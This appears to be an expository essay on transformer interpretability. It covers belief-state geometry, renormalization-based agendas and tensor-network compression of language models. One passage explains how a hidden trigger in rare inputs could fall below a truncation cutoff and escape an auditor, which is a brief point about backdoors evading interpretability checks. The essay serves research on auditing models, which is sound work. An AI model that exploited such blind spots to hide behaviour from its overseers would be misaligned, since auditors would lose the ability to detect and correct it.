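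Belief propagation infers a hidden root or a missing symbol in these sequences exactly, by passing probabilities up and down the tree. Its upward pass contracts a tree tensor network, multiplying the probabilities from the branches at each node and summing over their symbols. The trained transformers came close to the exact answers. Early in training they behaved as though longer correlations did not exist, then learned them one level of the tree at a time. The attention maps and probes showed successive layers combining information over longer and longer distances, matching the levels of the tree.

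That is good evidence that an ordinary transformer can learn something like a tree contraction, with depth corresponding to scale. But Garnier-Brun and colleagues gave their transformers as many layers as the tree has levels, which made the match easy to achieve. A large language model has dozens of layers and no single correct tree, so it may spread one scale across several layers or handle several scales in the same layer.

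### Belief states and the bond of a chain

The comparison with chains is even closer. Suppose a hidden Markov model generates a sequence and an observer knows its rules but can't see its state. The observer's belief state is the list of probabilities of the hidden states given the symbols so far. If η is the belief as a row vector, reading the symbol x changes it by

η → η·A(x) / (sum of the entries of η·A(x))

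where A(x) is the matrix that the corresponding chain uses for x. This is the calculation that a chain performs from left to right, except that we rescale the vector at each step so that it adds up to one. The belief state is therefore the vector on the chain's bond.

For example, suppose a process has two hidden states and keeps its current state with probability 0.9. One state produces a 1 with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. An observer starts with the belief (0.5, 0.5). After a 1, the belief is (0.8, 0.2), and after a second 1 it is about (0.92, 0.08). A 0 then changes it to (0.56, 0.44). With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible histories can form a fractal, a pattern with detail at every magnification.

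Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for these patterns in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol of sequences from known hidden Markov models, then fitted a linear map from the residual stream to the belief states. For a process with three hidden states, the map turned the final vectors into the predicted fractal. The transformer was not given the number of states, and its training objective did not include beliefs.

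The theory behind this work is computational mechanics, which Filan (2024), in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, describes as a sub-field of physics that studies how to predict random processes. According to this theory, an optimal predictor must distinguish any two histories that lead to different futures, even if they give the same probabilities for the next symbol. For example, a second process in the study repeatedly produces two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the two differ. The first bit doesn't affect the probabilities for the second, but the model has to remember the first bit to predict the third.

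In this case the belief states did not appear in the final vectors alone, but Shai and colleagues recovered them by combining vectors from several layers. The last layer only has to supply next-symbol probabilities, so it can merge belief states that give the same probabilities, while earlier layers keep them separate. This merging is a kind of coarse-graining, but it is based on relevance to the next symbol rather than length in the text, so a layer's depth need not correspond to a length scale.

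Small quantum systems can generate some sequences that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can. In *Neural Networks Leverage Nominally Quantum and Post-Quantum Representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained transformers and recurrent networks to predict the next symbol in such sequences. The networks learned to represent the states of the small quantum models. They also learned to represent the states of "post-quantum" generators, which are compact linear models that do not correspond to any quantum system. The networks ran on ordinary computers, so "quantum" refers only to the mathematics of the generator.

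These generators correspond to different kinds of chain. A hidden Markov model is a chain with no negative entries. A quantum generator is a chain that passes along a matrix, like the L used to compute Z in a Born machine. A post-quantum generator is a chain whose entries can have either sign but whose outputs happen to be valid probabilities. The results suggest that transformers are not limited to representing beliefs over ordinary hidden states when a smaller linear description exists.

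Like other linear probes, this method avoids the problem of gauge freedom but requires knowing what to look for. The researchers could compute the belief states here because they had chosen the generator, but nobody knows the generator for English.

If vectors of length 4,096 represented the belief about all future text exactly and linearly, the past and future could share at most ln 4,096, or about 8.3 nats, of mutual information, the same limit as for a chain with bond dimension 4,096. The measured dependence between passages of text grows quickly with their length, so long texts may well exceed that limit. A language model would then have to approximate the belief or store it in pieces across layers and positions, which would make it much harder to find.

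### An agenda for scale-aware interpretability

The experiments above start from a known hierarchy. Greenspan and colleagues propose developing methods based on renormalization that would find a hierarchy in a real model. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no new experiments.

They distinguish two ways in which renormalization could apply. Implicit renormalization is coarse-graining that a network does itself, during training or when it processes an input. Their clearest example is a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in steps. The noise level acts as the scale, since only the broad composition is visible at high noise, while edges and textures appear at low noise. For language models they see several candidates for the scale, such as the length of the context. A model has to track the topic and the speaker over many sentences but grammar over only a few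 words.

In explicit renormalization, a researcher uses a tool to coarse-grain a trained model. A sparse autoencoder is a rough example. With few features, it may find one for "scientist", and with more, that feature may split into separate ones for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The researcher sets the resolution by choosing the number of features. In the agenda's terms, the resolution should match the finest structure the network has learned or be deliberately coarser.

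A trained tree or MERA would probably count as implicit, because the designer fixes the sequence of scales, as in a diffusion model, and training determines what to keep at each scale. Cutting small singular values from a trained chain is explicit.

The goal is to guarantee that, with the coarse description held fixed, changes confined to the discarded directions can alter a chosen behaviour by at most a stated amount. Greenspan and colleagues call this separation of scales, and they want it to hold even for rare and potentially catastrophic inputs.

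Tensor networks already come with error bounds, but these are usually too weak for the guarantee the agenda requires. When Stoudenmire's algorithm builds a tree, the discarded eigenvalues measure only the average loss over the training data. Suppose a hidden trigger appears in one image out of 10,000 and all feature vectors have length 1. The directions specific to the trigger then contribute at most 0.01 per cent of the total. A cutoff of 0.1 per cent, the looser of the two he used for MNIST without labels, could delete them. The truncated model would be nearly perfect on average but would lack the directions an auditor most wanted to find.

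Greenspan and colleagues propose to develop a toy model of renormalization, in which small networks learn from data with a known hierarchy and researchers study how features combine and coarsen. They also propose a general renormalization tool that would extract features from real models at an adjustable scale. They base this plan on the history of sparse autoencoders, which grew out of a toy model of how networks store more features than they have dimensions. The work on grammars and on the random hierarchy model already supplies much of what the new toy model needs.

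They acknowledge "significant uncertainty" about which methods will transfer, and say that a model's natural scales will have to be found largely by experiment. They warn that critical points, on which much of the physics relies, may exist in neural networks only in special cases or not at all. They add that the tool may take too much computation for the largest models, and that guarantees proved in idealised settings may weaken in real ones.

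They also list possible explanations for a failure. If discarding small-scale components damages performance, the researcher may have chosen the wrong direction of coarse-graining, the wrong cutoff or the wrong measure of relevance, or a component that seems to fade at large scales may still affect the model's behaviour. The list helps researchers repair a method, but it makes the framework as a whole hard to refute, because they can blame any failure on the particular scheme. A convincing success would be a scheme, fixed in advance, that predicts a model's behaviour under new interventions better than sparse autoencoders do.

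An earlier case gives some reason to doubt that a formal resemblance to renormalization is enough to make learned features useful. Mehta and Schwab argued in 2014 that restricted Boltzmann machines perform a form of renormalization known from physics. According to Greenspan and colleagues, later work suggested that without further assumptions, these machines do not always recover the large-scale features that renormalization is meant to find.

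### The missing link with tensor networks

Neither the agenda nor the earlier plans it grew from mention tensor networks or MERA. PIBBSS (now Principles of Intelligence), the organisation behind those plans, did invite projects on numerical and real-space renormalization, the families of methods to which the density matrix renormalization group and MERA belong. It also asked for new architectures with "a more interpretable notion of scale and coarse-graining", which is a fair description of what a MERA is supposed to be. The agenda may omit tensor networks simply because it focuses on existing models, which are not tensor networks.

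The agenda does discuss one method that shows how close the two fields are. Real-space mutual information, which Koch-Janusz and Ringel introduced in 2018, compresses a small region of a system into a few variables that share as much information as possible with a distant environment. A buffer between the region and the environment removes the influence of short-range correlations, which is also the purpose of a disentangler. But an isometry in Stoudenmire's trees keeps the directions in which a block varies most, while this method keeps whatever predicts distant parts of the system. For text, keeping what predicts distant parts seems better suited to finding a topic, because the exact wording of a sentence varies a great deal but does little to predict a paragraph several pages later.

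Researchers have demonstrated the method on physical systems, and it can use distances on a graph where there is no regular grid. Applying it to a transformer would still require defining distance. The obvious choice is the distance between token positions, and one could check the result on texts generated from a known grammar before trying real ones.

### Decomposing a model after training

People already apply tensor networks to trained transformers, mostly to make them smaller. CompactifAI rewrites weight matrices of the language model LLaMA2-7B as matrix product operators, then briefly trains the model to recover lost accuracy. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* reports that this removed about 70 per cent of the parameters and kept 97 per cent of the average benchmark score. TensorLLM compresses only the attention weights, and the compressed model scored about 7 per cent higher than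 the original on average.

If discarding part of the attention weights improves the answers, the discarded part may have been noise, and the remaining part may better describe what the model has learned. Explaining the improvement would require identifying what the remaining directions represent and predicting what happens when one of them is removed. The survey compares compression methods by size, accuracy and speed. It treats three works as substantive contributions to interpretability, and none of them starts from a compressed model.

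Those works are TensorLens, the bilinear layers of Pearce and colleagues, and PolySAE. PolySAE is a sparse autoencoder that adds products of two or three features to its reconstruction of a model's internal vectors. An ordinary sparse autoencoder adds up features, so it can't distinguish a compound concept from the mere presence of its parts. The products can represent the compound directly, with about 3 per cent more parameters on the small language model GPT-2. Like the bilinear autoencoders that Dooms and Gauderis applied to Qwen3-0.6B, PolySAE uses multilinear algebra to describe the vectors inside an ordinary transformer without replacing any of its parts. Describing the vectors this way seems a more promising way to explain the model than compressing its weights.

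The shape of a compressed matrix is largely arbitrary. Writing a matrix as a chain groups its rows by number, but the hidden units of a feed-forward layer have no natural order, and renumbering them consistently leaves the layer's function unchanged. The compression method TQCompressor improves compression by rearranging a matrix's rows and columns before decomposing it. The bonds therefore depend on the numbering as well as on what the model computes. Any interpretation of them should hold under a different numbering, or come with a reason for preferring one.

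Coarse-graining a network's activity avoids some of this, because the data can determine which units belong together. *Diffusion-Guided Renormalization of Neural Systems via Tensor Networks* (Kodama, 2025) develops such a method for neuroscience. The method infers a graph of connections from recorded neural activity and orders the neurons by the communities they form. A hierarchical tensor network with isometries then compresses their joint probabilities step by step. Kodama tests the graph inference on simulated networks of spiking neurons and proposes extensions to artificial intelligence.

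The same procedure could in principle group the units of a transformer, where the grouping would be easier to check than in a brain. A researcher can record every unit, change any group and run the model again. For example, if a coarse variable represented the subject of a sentence, altering it should change the verb's agreement without changing the topic.
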